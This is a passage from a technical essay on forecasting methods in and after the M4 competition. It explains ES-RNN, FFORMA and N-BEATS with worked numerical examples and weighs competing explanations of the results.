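In the example, this quarter's sales become $\log(200/160)$, or 0.22. If the product sold 228 units in the previous quarter, which had a seasonal factor of 1.2, those sales become $\log(228/240)$, or −0.05. A series with sales in the millions would give inputs of similar size. The logarithm also reduces the effect of outliers, since a value ten times the level enters the network as 2.3 instead of 10.

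The network also receives six numbers that identify the series' domain, such as finance or industry. The code that Smyl and colleagues published in 2018 adds a little random noise to the window, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular series.

Smyl's earlier networks relied on STL to remove seasonality before training. Smyl thought this worked badly on the M3 monthly data, and argued that such procedures tend to be least accurate near the end of a series, where accuracy matters most for the forecast, and were not designed to prepare data for a network. In ES-RNN, the seasonal adjustment is part of the model, and training improves it along with the rest.

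### From the network's outputs to a forecast

The network produces one number $z_k$ for each step of the horizon, and the method reverses the earlier steps:

$$\hat y_{t+k} = e^{z_k}\,\ell_t\,s_{t+k}$$

Take the level of 200, seasonal factors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 for the next four quarters, and network outputs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The forecasts are:

- Quarter 1: $e^{0.01} \times 200 \times 0.9 = 181.8$
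- Quarter 2: $e^{0.02} \times 200 \times 1.0 = 204.0$
- Quarter 3: $e^{0.03} \times 200 \times 1.2 = 247.3$
- Quarter 4: $e^{0.04} \times 200 \times 0.9 = 187.3$

M4 required forecasts for eight quarters, so the real network has eight outputs. An output of 0.01 means that seasonally adjusted sales are forecast to be about 1% above the current level. If every output were zero, the forecast would be the current level times the seasonal factors, which is exponential smoothing without a trend. The network therefore replaces Holt's slope, but its outputs need not lie on a straight line. They can rise and then flatten, for instance, if many series in the training data did so after a similar stretch of history.

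### Fitting the parameters together

Smyl sorts the numbers in the model into three groups, according to whether they differ between series and whether they change over time.

| Group | What it contains | Differs between series | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-series constants | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the first seasonal factors | Yes | No |
| Per-series states | Level, later seasonal factors, LSTM states | Yes | Yes |
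| Shared weights | All the weights of the network | No | No |

A local method such as ETS has per-series constants and states, but no shared weights. A purely global recurrent network also has per-series states, but it has shared weights instead of per-series constants.

A quarterly series has six constants (two smoothing parameters and four initial factors) and a monthly series has 14. The 24,000 quarterly series in M4 have 144,000 constants in total. The shared network for quarterly data, with four LSTM layers of 40 units each, has a little under 50,000 weights. Most of the parameters are therefore local, although each series has only a few.

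To train on a series, the program first calculates all the levels and seasonal factors from that series' current constants. It then prepares the windows, runs the network through them in order and measures the forecast errors at every step. Next, it works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the total error, and adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent. The errors on one series change that series' constants and the shared weights, but no other series' constants.

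The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ affects a forecast in several ways, which the logarithm of the forecast makes easy to separate:

$$\frac{\partial \log \hat y_{t+k}}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{\ell_t}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \alpha} + \frac{1}{s_{t+k}}\frac{\partial s_{t+k}}{\partial \alpha} + \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \alpha}$$

The first term is the effect of $\alpha$ on the level that multiplies the network's output, and the second is its effect on the seasonal factor. The third arises because changing $\alpha$ also changes the network's inputs. In the example, the latest adjusted sales were 250 and the previous level was 187.5, so ignoring earlier quarters, raising $\alpha$ by 0.01 would raise the level by 0.625, or 0.3%. If sales were later higher than forecast, the first term would push $\alpha$ upwards.

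Gradient descent could push $\alpha$ below 0 or above 1, where smoothing makes no sense. The program therefore adjusts an unrestricted number and converts it into $\alpha$ with the S-shaped function used in the LSTM's gates. It similarly uses the exponential function to keep the initial seasonal factors positive.

Ordinary neural network software at the time ran every training example through the same fixed calculation. In ES-RNN, the calculation differs by series because it includes constants specific to each one. DyNet could rebuild the calculation for each example, which made the method practical. But the original program was slow because it processed one series at a time (Redd, Khin and Marini, 2019, *Fast ES-RNN*).

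Another drawback of the per-series constants is that ES-RNN cannot forecast a new product until someone estimates or assumes that product's smoothing parameters and seasonal factors. A purely global network can forecast it without this step. The drawback did not matter in M4, where entrants had every series in advance.

### Dilated LSTMs

An ordinary LSTM computes its state from the state one step earlier. A dilated LSTM goes back $d$ steps instead:

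$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-d} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t$$

The gates likewise use the hidden state $h_{t-d}$ in place of $h_{t-1}$. With $d = 1$, this is the ordinary LSTM again.

The quarterly network has four layers, with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the third layer, the state for this spring is computed directly from the state for last spring. In the fourth, information from two years ago reaches the present in one step, whereas an ordinary LSTM would need eight. The training signal has less chance to fade over fewer steps. The layers with short dilations still follow recent changes.

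Stacking several layers makes a network harder to train, so ES-RNN has shortcuts that carry information past some of them. In the quarterly network, the output of the first two layers is added to the output of the last two. The monthly network has dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12, with the shortcuts inside the cells. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020), in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, write the hidden state of layer $m$ as

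$$h_t^{(m)} = o_t^{(m)} \odot \left(\tanh C_t^{(m)} + h_t^{(m-1)}\right)$$

for every layer above the first. Each of these layers starts from the output of the layer below and only has to learn what to add to it.

For yearly and weekly data, Smyl added an attention mechanism. The cell takes a weighted average of the last $d$ hidden states instead of using only the one from $d$ steps back, and a small extra network computes the weights. In the weekly model, the average can cover the past 52 weeks. Attention made the calculations much slower but occasionally gave the best results.

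Smyl believed that for seasonal data one dilation should match the seasonal period and another should be close to the forecast horizon, and chose the rest of the architecture by experiment. Smyl thinks this search probably overfitted the architecture to the validation data, and expects a more standard arrangement would have worked well for the monthly series too.

### Correcting a bias and smoothing the level

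M4 scored forecasts with sMAPE and MASE, which both divide absolute errors by a measure of scale. ES-RNN had already put every series on a common scale, so Smyl at first trained it to minimise plain absolute errors. But on validation data, the forecasts were too high on average.

Smyl suspected that the logarithm made the forecasts too high on average. Suppose the correct output is 0, and the network is equally likely to return 0.2 or −0.2. With a level of 200 and no seasonality, the forecasts are 244.3 and 163.7. The errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, but the forecasts average 204, which is 2% too high.

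The remedy was the pinball loss, another name for the quantile loss that MQ-RNN uses, with the quantile $\tau$ usually set just below 0.5. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors of the same size in either direction give the same loss. At $\tau = 0.48$, a forecast that is 10 too high gives a loss of 5.2 and one that is 10 too low gives 4.8, so training produces slightly lower forecasts. The final settings were 0.45 for quarterly data, 0.47 for weekly data, and 0.49 for monthly, daily and hourly data. Yearly data stayed at 0.5 because it needed no correction.

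Smyl trained separate models for the prediction intervals. Their last layer had twice as many outputs, to give a lower and an upper limit for each step, and their loss was M4's interval score without its denominator. The intervals still had some upward bias, since actual values fell below the lower limit more often than they rose above the upper one.

A second addition to the loss penalises an uneven level. If the level moves up and down with the seasons, the seasonal factors have not captured the whole seasonal pattern. Some of it then remains in the network's inputs, where the network may fit accidental patterns instead of the trend. The penalty uses the change in the level's growth rate from one step to the next:

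$$P = \lambda \cdot \text{mean of}\left(\log\frac{\ell_{t+2}}{\ell_{t+1}} - \log\frac{\ell_{t+1}}{\ell_t}\right)^2$$

A level that grows by exactly 2% every quarter has no penalty. If the level instead alternates between 200 and 210, its growth rate changes by about 0.098 each quarter, and the square of that change is 0.0095. With $\lambda = 80$, the setting for quarterly data, the penalty is 0.76, whereas a forecast error of 10% adds only about 0.05 to the loss. Training therefore strongly favours a smooth level, which it can obtain by lowering $\alpha$ or by moving the fluctuation into the seasonal factors. The multiplier $\lambda$ was 50 for monthly data, 100 for daily and weekly data and 10 for hourly data, and yearly data had no penalty. Smyl found that changing $\lambda$ by half made little difference.

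### Averaging many forecasts

Smyl averaged forecasts at several levels before submitting them. Each training run made between 10 and 37 passes through the data, depending on the frequency of the series and on whether the model produced forecasts or intervals, and Smyl averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes. Smyl also averaged over six to nine complete runs, each starting from different random weights. Adding more runs did not improve results on validation data.

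For monthly and quarterly data, each run also split the series at random into two halves and trained a separate network on each half. Each series was therefore grouped with different series in each run, which made the forecasts more varied before they were averaged.

For the other four frequencies, Smyl used an "ensemble of specialists", a refined version of the scheme from the M3 experiments. For yearly data, it worked as follows.

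1. Create five networks with the same design, and give each a random half of the series.
2. Train each network for one pass on its own series, then measure its errors on the past values of all the series.
3. For each series, rank the five networks by these errors and assign the series to the best four.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the validation error starts to rise.

The forecast for a series is the average of the forecasts from its four best networks. With five final passes and seven runs, for example, each yearly forecast would be the average of 140 forecasts (4 × 5 × 7).

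The method groups series by which networks forecast them best, so there is no need to decide in advance which series are alike. Series from unrelated sources can look similar, and a general measure of similarity may not show which series are useful to train on together. The method assumes that a network that did well on a series' past will do well on its future. The specialisation was mild in M4, though, because each series was assigned to four of the five networks, so the average network still trained on 80% of the collection.

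Smyl had seen gains of about 3% from specialists on the M3 monthly data, but found that the gain varied with the data and the quality of the networks. He tried both kinds of ensemble on the yearly data. For the daily, weekly and hourly data, he chose specialists without testing the alternative.

### How much each part contributed

Smyl held out the last part of each series, equal in length to the forecast horizon, and made nearly all these choices by backtesting on it. When Smyl also tested on the period before that, the results agreed closely. Many series were too short for a second test, so Smyl based most decisions on one.

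The paper includes several remarks about what mattered:

- Ordinary LSTMs in place of dilated ones gave slightly worse forecasts.
- Replacing the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one would have caused a larger loss of accuracy.
- The smoothness of the level affected accuracy substantially, and ES-RNN might not have won M4 without the penalty.
- The LSTM's size mattered little, and states of more than about 30 numbers brought no gain in accuracy.

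These are Smyl's recollections of many experiments. Smyl published no table of errors for them and no ablation study of the M4 entry, which would have removed one part at a time, retrained the model and reported the change in error on the same test data. The remark about non-recurrent networks is the vaguest, because "would have happened" doesn't make clear what alternative Smyl tested or how large the loss was. It is therefore weak evidence that the model won because its network was recurrent.

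ES-RNN did worse than the best entries on daily and weekly data, partly because Smyl had concentrated on the three frequencies that made up 95% of M4. Work after the competition showed that gradient descent was also changing the smoothing parameters too slowly, so they were still moving when training ended. Smyl gave them a learning rate three times as high as the network's, after which they settled, and accuracy on daily and weekly data rose to the level of the best benchmarks.

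The smoothing parameters may have moved so slowly because of how the program trained. It updated the shared weights with every series in the collection, but updated a series' own parameters only when training reached that series. The daily model made 13 passes through the data, so each network could adjust a series' smoothing parameters at most 13 times.

### The 2019 version for graphics processors

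Smyl wrote ES-RNN in C++ for ordinary processors and ran several copies in parallel. Redd and colleagues rewrote it in Python with PyTorch, a neural network library, so it could run on a graphics processor. They stored the constants of all the series in one table and looked up the relevant rows for each batch, which let the program train on up to 2,048 series at once. They report that 15 passes through the data ran 322 times as fast as in the original on quarterly series and 113 times as fast on monthly ones.

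Its accuracy is harder to judge. They report these values of sMAPE, in per cent:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 14.85 | 10.18 | 13.43 |
| Original ES-RNN | 13.18 | 9.68 | 12.13 |
| Version for graphics processors | 14.42 | 10.09 | 10.81 |

The monthly figure comes from different data than the M4 winner's, so the two can't be compared directly, although the monthly figure looks much better. To make batches easy to build, Redd and colleagues cut all series of the same frequency to the same length and dropped any that were shorter. For quarterly and monthly data the length was 72 values, which removed at least a quarter of the series in each group. They acknowledge that this may have left out the harder series. Their overall claim of an 11.2% improvement over Comb has the same problem, since Comb's score includes the short series.

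On yearly and quarterly data, the new version barely beat Comb. It had no attention mechanism, which Redd and colleagues suggest as a reason for the weak yearly result. Its smoothing equations could not switch seasonality off for yearly series, and it lacked the penalties on an uneven level and on large values in the LSTM's cell state. The new version shows that the original was slow because of how Smyl programmed it and that per-series constants need not prevent fast training, but it does not show that the faster program forecasts as well as the original.

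### Electricity demand: the later models

Smyl later developed the method further with Grzegorz Dudek and Paweł Pełka of Częstochowa University of Technology, using data on electricity demand in 35 European countries. With so few series, the shared network had far less variety to learn from than in M4, but the dates were known and the hourly records were long.

Dudek and colleagues began with monthly demand and kept the M4 monthly design almost unchanged. They forecast the twelve months of 2014 for each country, in some cases from only a few years of data. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 4.48% for the hybrid, 5.05% for ETS, 5.65% for ARIMA and 6.11% for an ordinary LSTM. Four much simpler methods did slightly better than the hybrid, with errors of 4.37% to 4.47%. These methods find past years with a similar pattern, average what came next, and use ETS to forecast the overall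 level and spread. All these results come from a single test year.

#### Hourly demand and a changing smoothing parameter

Hourly demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021), in *ES-dRNN*, handled the first two with a set of 168 seasonal factors, one for each hour of the week, and gave the network the date to help with the third. They also let the network control the smoothing. Every day it outputs a correction $\Delta\alpha_t$ along with its forecasts, and the next day's smoothing parameter is

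$$\alpha_{t+1} = \sigma(I_\alpha + \Delta\alpha_t)$$

The starting value $I_\alpha = -3.5$ gives $\alpha = 0.03$, so the level normally changes very slowly. A correction of 1 would raise $\alpha$ to 0.08, and the level would react more than twice as fast. The parameter for the seasonal factors works the same way. In the M4 entry, each series had its own fixed smoothing parameters, whereas here a shared network sets them from the recent behaviour of the series and the calendar.

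The researchers also designed a new recurrent cell. A dilated LSTM skips the most recent state, but this cell uses both the recent and the delayed one:

$$C_t = u_t \odot \left(f_t \odot C_{t-1} + (1-f_t) \odot C_{t-d}\right) + (1-u_t) \odot \tilde C_t$$

The gate $f_t$ sets the balance between yesterday's state and the state $d$ days ago, and $u_t$ sets how much of this mixture to keep when new information arrives.

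They trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and forecast each day of 2018 one day ahead. The averaged forecasts of 100 networks had a MAPE of 2.23%, against 3.11% for exponential smoothing and 3.30% for ARIMA. The closest competitor, at 2.48%, was a simple network that averages past patterns, weighted by their similarity to the present one. The hybrid was the most accurate method in every country except France and Montenegro. Training one network took less than an hour on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

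This time Smyl and colleagues did publish an ablation study. Every row below except the last is for an average of 100 networks.

| Version | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 2.227 |
| Without the delayed states | 2.231 |
| Ordinary LSTM cell | 2.245 |
| Without exponential smoothing | 2.267 |
| Without calendar and level inputs | 2.286 |
| Without calendar, level and seasonal inputs | 2.345 |
| Full model, one network | 2.36 |

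Averaging 100 networks lowered the error by 5.5%, more than any single component did. Removing exponential smoothing raised the error by only 1.8%, and removing the delayed states raised it by 0.2%. Even without smoothing, the model was far more accurate than ETS or ARIMA.

The smoothing may well have mattered more in M4. With electricity demand, the network receives the day of the week and the week of the year as inputs, so it can learn the seasonal pattern from them. The M4 series had no dates and came from many sources with different seasonal patterns, so the network relied mainly on the smoothing equations to handle seasonality. The study is therefore better evidence about forecasting electricity demand than about why ES-RNN won.

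#### Attention and any quantile

The next version, described in *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2022), added an attention mechanism different from the one in M4. It weights the cell's inputs, such as particular hours of the past week, and changes those weights from day to day. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Forecasting Time Series with Multiple Seasonality*, by the same group, compared recurrent cells and found that those with both dilation and attention did best on this kind of data.

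The latest model in the line seems to be the one in *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues, April 2024), a single network designed to forecast any quantile a grid operator might ask for. The network takes the quantile level $q$ as an input. During training, Smyl and colleagues drew a random $q$ for each series and used the pinball loss for that $q$, with more draws near 0 and 1 because extreme quantiles are harder to learn. After training, the operator enters the quantile needed.

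A network trained this way can forecast a higher value for the 40% quantile than for the 60% quantile, which is impossible in a valid distribution. The researchers therefore sorted the forecasts for each hour from lowest to highest. Without sorting, the error of the whole distribution was about 35% higher, although the central forecast was almost as accurate.

They applied the same idea to N-BEATS, a deep network without recurrence, and tested both on forecasting the next 48 hours of demand throughout 2018. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of the whole forecast distribution, so lower is better.

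| Method | CRPS | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any-quantile ES-RNN | 195.9 | 2.32 |
| Any-quantile N-BEATS | 211.2 | 2.47 |
| WaveNet (best of the other networks) | 293.4 | 3.39 |
| Exponential smoothing | 325.8 | 3.48 |
| Theta | 330.0 | 3.56 |
| ARIMA | 353.5 | 3.74 |
| DeepAR | 378.5 | 3.95 |

The recurrent hybrid was significantly more accurate than N-BEATS in 24 countries and significantly less accurate in five. But the models differ in more than recurrence, because the hybrid also had exponential smoothing and calendar inputs, while N-BEATS received only the past week of demand and the quantile level.

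The large gap between the hybrid and the statistical methods should also be read with some caution. Smyl and colleagues split each country's record into 24 daily series, one for each hour, and fitted a separate statistical model to each. Those models could not use the pattern from one hour to the next, and had no calendar input to mark public holidays. The researchers did not test the versions of exponential smoothing that handle several seasonal cycles at once. The dates they give also place the test year, 2018, inside the validation period. This may be a misprint for 2017. If it is not, the researchers chose their settings partly on the test data.

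The 2024 model still has some parameters for each series. Their learning rate is 30 times that of the shared weights, compared with three times in Smyl's repair of the M4 entry. Replacing its attentive cells with ordinary LSTMs raised the CRPS by 4%, and using three layers instead of five raised it by 3%. The 2021 and 2024 ablation studies did not include a separately trained network for each country, so the results do not separate the benefit of the hybrid design from that of pooling the series.

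## 2018 to 2021: what explained the M4 result

ES-RNN combined so many ideas that its win alone could not show which of them mattered. Forecasters soon offered three explanations.

The M4 organisers credited the result to mixing statistics and machine learning, and in 2018 they called hybrids and combinations the way forward. *On the M4.0 forecasting competition* (Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) puts more weight on averaging, noting that combinations of methods took second to sixth place, and 15 of the top 25 places. The third explanation is that the winner used cross-learning, estimating shared parameters from many series. Smyl describes this as a requirement for using machine learning successfully, and *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods* (Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) calls it one of the most promising innovations of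 M4.

These explanations lead to different advice. If averaging explains the M4 result, the retailer can run a few free methods on each product and average their forecasts. If cross-learning explains it, the retailer should train one model on all its products.

Januschowski and colleagues think the organisers framed the question badly. They observe that in the M4 debate, "statistical" seemed to mean exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" meant either everything else or just neural networks and random forests. Comparing two such loosely defined groups could not show which property made a method accurate.

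ES-RNN fits all three explanations because it contains smoothing equations, averages many networks and trains them across series. The runner-up, FFORMA, also fits all three.

### FFORMA

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) starts from nine ordinary methods, all from the *forecast* package for R, fitted to each series separately. Montero-Manso (2018) lists them in *Methodology*: ARIMA, ETS, Theta, the naïve and seasonal naïve forecasts, a random walk with drift, a smoothing model for complicated seasonality, an autoregression on seasonally adjusted data, and a small neural network. FFORMA adds a way to set how much weight each method gets on each series.

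It bases the weights on 42 features, which are numbers that describe a series. They include its length, its seasonal period and the correlation between neighbouring values. Another is the strength of the trend,

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(z)}\right)$$

where $z$ is the seasonally adjusted series and $r$ is what remains of it after removing the trend. If the variances are 20 and 4, the strength is 0.8.

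The procedure has four steps.

1. Hold out the end of every series, fit the nine methods to the rest, and measure each method's error on the held-out values with a version of the M4 score.
2. Compute the 42 features of every shortened series.
3. Train a model on the whole collection to turn a series' features into nine weights.
4. Return to the full series, compute their features, and average the nine new forecasts with the weights from the model.

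The model in step 3 consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trend strength is above 0.8, and ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the sum of the earlier ones. For each method $i$ the trees produce a score $s_i$, and FFORMA converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

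With only three methods, scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69 would give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the methods forecast 100, 110 and 130 units, the combined forecast would be 109.

Training minimises the weighted average of the methods' errors, $L = \sum_i w_i E_i$, summed over all series. Changing one score changes this by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = w_i\,(E_i - L)$$

If the three methods had errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, $L$ would be 0.96 and the slopes would be −0.08, 0.012 and 0.068. Training would therefore raise the first method's score and lower the other two, for this series and for others with similar features.

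This loss ignores one of the main benefits of averaging, which is that errors can cancel. If two methods forecast 90 and 110 and the actual value is 100, the loss counts an error of 10 even though their average is right. FFORMA therefore learns which methods tend to be accurate on which series, but not which methods make errors that cancel. Errors can still cancel when it averages the forecasts, but it isn't trained to make this happen.

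FFORMA used a simpler method for its prediction intervals. It centred them on the combined forecast and set their width by weighting the intervals of Theta and the two naïve methods. Each step of the horizon had its own set of weights, which was the same for every series.

FFORMA learns its weights from many series, but the nine forecasts it combines are local, each made from one series alone. For a product with three years of sales, what the trees learned from thousands of other series affects only the choice of weights, so the final forecast always lies between the lowest and highest of the nine. ES-RNN can learn from other series that growth of a certain kind usually fades, whereas FFORMA can only give more weight to a method that already assumes fading growth.

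Learning the weights improved accuracy modestly. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *FFORMA* that their method beat a simple combination of forecasts as well as the popular single methods. In M4 its OWA was 0.838, against about 0.848 for the sixth-placed entry, which took the median of four statistical methods and used no information from other series. Some of this 1.2% gain may come from combining nine methods instead of four.

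In *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) replaced FFORMA's hand-picked features with automatically generated ones and widened its pool of methods. Their results on the M4 data were significantly better than FFORMA's.

### N-BEATS

In 2019 a neural network with no smoothing equations beat the M4 winner on the M4 data. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) set out to challenge the organisers' view that the future lay in hybrids and combinations. Its network is purely global, meaning it has no parameters for individual series. It also has no recurrent state, and it forecasts each series from a window of that series' own past.

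N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. Each block is a small feed-forward network that reads a window of past values and produces two outputs. One is a partial forecast $\hat y_\ell$ of the whole horizon. The other, which Oreshkin and colleagues call the backcast, is the block's reconstruction $\hat x_\ell$ of the window it has just read. The next block receives only what the backcast failed to reproduce, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial ones:

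$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat x_\ell, \qquad \hat y = \sum_\ell \hat y_\ell$$

Suppose a product sold 90, 100, 130 and 120 units in the last four quarters. The first block might capture only the average level, so its backcast and forecast are both 110 for every quarter. Subtracting the backcast from the sales leaves −20, −10, 20 and 10. The second block takes these four numbers as input, captures a seasonal pattern and forecasts the same values for next year. The two forecasts add up to 90, 100, 130 and 120. Real blocks need not separate level and seasonality this cleanly.

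Inside a block, four layers turn the window into a short list of coefficients, and each of the block's outputs is a sum of fixed curves weighted by those coefficients. In the generic version, the network learns the curves during training. An interpretable version prescribes them, so the first group of blocks can produce only smooth polynomial trends and the second only repeating waves. A user can then plot the trend and the seasonal part of a forecast separately.

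Oreshkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each M4 frequency but used the same architecture for all of them, whereas Smyl had designed a different one for each frequency. They did not rescale the series. Their loss functions divided each error by the size or variability of the series, so large series could not dominate the training.

Like Smyl, they relied on averaging. Their final forecast was the median of the forecasts from 180 networks, which differed in their random starting weights, the error measure they minimised (one of three), and the length of their input window (two to seven times the horizon). Training one network on all of M4 took between half an hour and two hours on a graphics processor.

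| OWA | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Theta (Legaki and Koutsouri) | 0.788 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.861 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.838 |
| ES-RNN | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, both versions combined | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |

N-BEATS improved on ES-RNN by 3.2%, a wider margin than ES-RNN's lead over FFORMA. The generic version alone scored 0.797 and the interpretable one 0.798, so prescribing trends and seasonal waves made almost no difference to accuracy. Ensemble size also mattered little, since the generic version scored 0.803 with 18 networks instead of 180.

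N-BEATS's advantage varied by type of series. Oreshkin and colleagues divided M4 into 31 groups by frequency and domain, and found a significant difference in favour of N-BEATS in 18 of them. But on the almost 11,000 monthly microeconomic series, ES-RNN's sMAPE was 0.34 percentage points lower.

N-BEATS also had an advantage over the M4 entrants, because the test values had been public since July 2018. Its designers chose their settings on a validation set taken from the training data, but they could see how the M4 entries had performed on the test. Results on other data make it less likely that they had merely fitted the M4 test. On the 1,311 series of an older tourism competition, the same architecture had a mean absolute percentage error of 18.5%, against 19.4% for the best entrant and 20.9% for ETS. On M3, its sMAPE was 12.4%, compared with 13.0% for Theta.

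N-BEATS showed that a neural forecaster can be accurate without statistical equations inside it. Smyl's equations may still have been the best way to make a recurrent network work on series without dates, since the two kinds of network may have different requirements. N-BEATS also weakens Smyl's case for recurrence, because it did better than the full ES-RNN without using recurrence.

### Testing the three explanations

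Löning and Király tested a hybrid of statistics and machine learning without cross-learning. They took Legaki and Koutsouri's modified Theta method, fitted a random forest to its errors on each series, and added the predicted errors to the forecast. This made the forecasts worse overall, raising OWA from 0.876 in their re-run of the modified Theta method to 0.925. Only the daily and hourly forecasts improved, and only slightly.

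The table compares this hybrid with the other methods. The OWA scores for the two methods that use a random forest come from Löning and Király's re-run, whose scores are slightly higher than the official ones.

| Method | Mixes statistics and machine learning | Averages several models | Learns across series | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | No | Yes | Yes | 0.795 |
| ES-RNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.821 |
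| FFORMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.838 |
| Median of four statistical methods | No | Yes | No | 0.848 |
| Modified Theta | No | No | No | 0.861 |
| Modified Theta with random forest | Yes | Only the trees | No | 0.925 |
| Random forest for each series | No | Only the trees | No | 0.994 |
| Very deep plain network | No | Yes | Yes | 1.030 |

Combining statistical methods with machine learning has the weakest support of the three explanations. The most accurate method does not combine them, and a hybrid fitted to one series at a time was less accurate than its statistical component alone.

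The evidence for averaging is stronger. All four methods with an OWA below 0.85 average several models, and the median of four local models comes close to that accuracy. But an average depends on the quality of the models in it. Nikolopoulos and colleagues ask who deserves the credit when somebody averages Theta, ARIMA and ETS, and quote the football manager José Mourinho's remark that a good omelette needs good eggs. In *The M4 forecasting competition* (2019), Fry and Brundage, who worked on forecasting at Google, distinguish plain averaging from "smart combinations" designed for the problem at hand, and count both ES-RNN and FFORMA as smart combinations.

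ES-RNN and N-BEATS both average networks that each learned from many series, so averaging and cross-learning are not really competing explanations for their results. The score of a single N-BEATS network would help separate the two effects, but even the 18-network version is a large average.

The top three methods in the table all use cross-learning, which is the best evidence for it. Cross-learning can also fail badly, as it did for the network in the bottom row. That network comes from an experiment in which Oreshkin and colleagues removed the links between the blocks of N-BEATS but kept the number of layers, the pooled training and an ensemble of 18. OWA rose from 0.803 to 0.822 when every block read the original window instead of the remainder, and to 0.811 when only the last block made a forecast. With both changes, and each block simply feeding the next, N-BEATS became a very deep feed-forward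 network and scored 1.030, worse than Naïve2.

Pooled feed-forward networks can be accurate without these links. The problem here was probably the depth, since networks with dozens of layers and no shortcuts are notoriously hard to train. A single block is an ordinary network of about five layers. Trained across series, it had an sMAPE of 11.15% on validation data, less than 2% higher than the 10.94% for the full design, a chain of 30 blocks.

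The cleanest test of cross-learning would be to train the same model on each series separately and then on all of them together. Semenoglou and colleagues came closer to this than M4 had by comparing several neural networks trained across series with traditional models fitted one series at a time. But the two groups also differed in the type of model, so a difference in accuracy could come from the extra data or from the flexibility of the networks.

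### Series length and number

The M4 scores do not consistently show cross-learning helping more when series are shorter, although one would expect it to. Compared with the modified Theta method, N-BEATS lowered OWA by 11% on quarterly series and 10% on monthly ones, but by only 4% on yearly series, which are the shortest. Yearly series have no seasonal pattern, and perhaps a cautious extension of the trend captures most of what can be predicted.

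A local machine learning model can do poorly even on long series. Löning and Király's local random forest did very well on the hourly series but had an OWA of 1.078 on the daily series, which are more than twice as long on average. Most daily series have no strong cycle to learn, so extra history adds little.

A pooled network seems able to forecast well even when trained on few series. Oreshkin and colleagues used the same N-BEATS architecture on the 48,000 monthly series of M4 and on a group of only 174 series in M3. On the smaller group, its sMAPE was 4.24%, against 4.41% for Theta and 4.26% for LGT, Smyl's local smoothing model. On the 645 yearly series of M3, however, LGT was more accurate than N-BEATS, at 15.2% against 15.9%, so a well-designed local model can still beat a pooled network on a few hundred short series.

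### Weak entries and missing information

The six pure machine learning entries in M4 finished 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th. One objection to drawing strong conclusions from these ranks is that six teams are a small sample, and some may have built poor models. N-BEATS supports this objection, since it is a pure network and could evidently have won.

Even with better software, though, the local neural benchmarks remained worse than Naïve2 in Löning and Király's re-run, as did most of the other local machine learning methods they tried. Tuning did not help. When they tuned the length of the random forest's input window for each series, its OWA worsened from 0.994 to 1.047. With so little data per series, tuning one more setting seems to have added more noise than accuracy.

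Löning and Király also object that M4's organizers compared models trained on one series with models trained on many without saying so. They consider this unfair, and point out that a shared model makes the errors on different series depend on one another, so an average over 100,000 series is less reliable than it looks. The charge of unfairness matters little for the ranking, because every entrant had all the series and could have pooled them, but it is a serious problem for any claim that statistical methods beat machine learning, since the difference may be due to the amount of training data rather than the type of model.

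Fry and Brundage object that the competition left out information that forecasters in their work at Google nearly always have besides the past values, such as a product's category, its place in a hierarchy or the weather. This information is sometimes more useful than the past values. Machine learning methods had done very well in Kaggle contests, which usually supply such information, and poorly in the M competitions, which do not. They suggest that the missing information may help explain the difference.

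They also suggest that statistical methods may have done well in M4 because its series were smooth and regular, which suits exponential smoothing. They compared the M4 series with the 145,000 Wikipedia series that Suilin's recurrent network had forecast. The Wikipedia series had weaker seasonality and much higher spectral entropy, a measure of how close a series is to pure noise.

The two contests differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. N-BEATS beat every M4 entry without using dates, categories or explanatory variables. Missing information therefore did not prevent pooled networks from winning, though it may have reduced their advantage.

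### Series that revealed one another's future

A more serious worry is that some M4 series contained the values that entrants had to forecast for others. A University of Tartu team of 24 students and an instructor exploited this in the daily data. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes the correlator, the method that exposed the problem.

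The correlator takes the last 14 days of a series and searches all 4,227 daily series for a 14-day stretch with the same shape. If the best match has a correlation of at least 0.9999, the correlator copies the 14 days after that stretch, rescaled to match the series it is forecasting. Suppose the matching stretch has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the last 14 days of the series being forecast have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. If the first value after the match is 60, two standard deviations above the mean, the forecast is 240.

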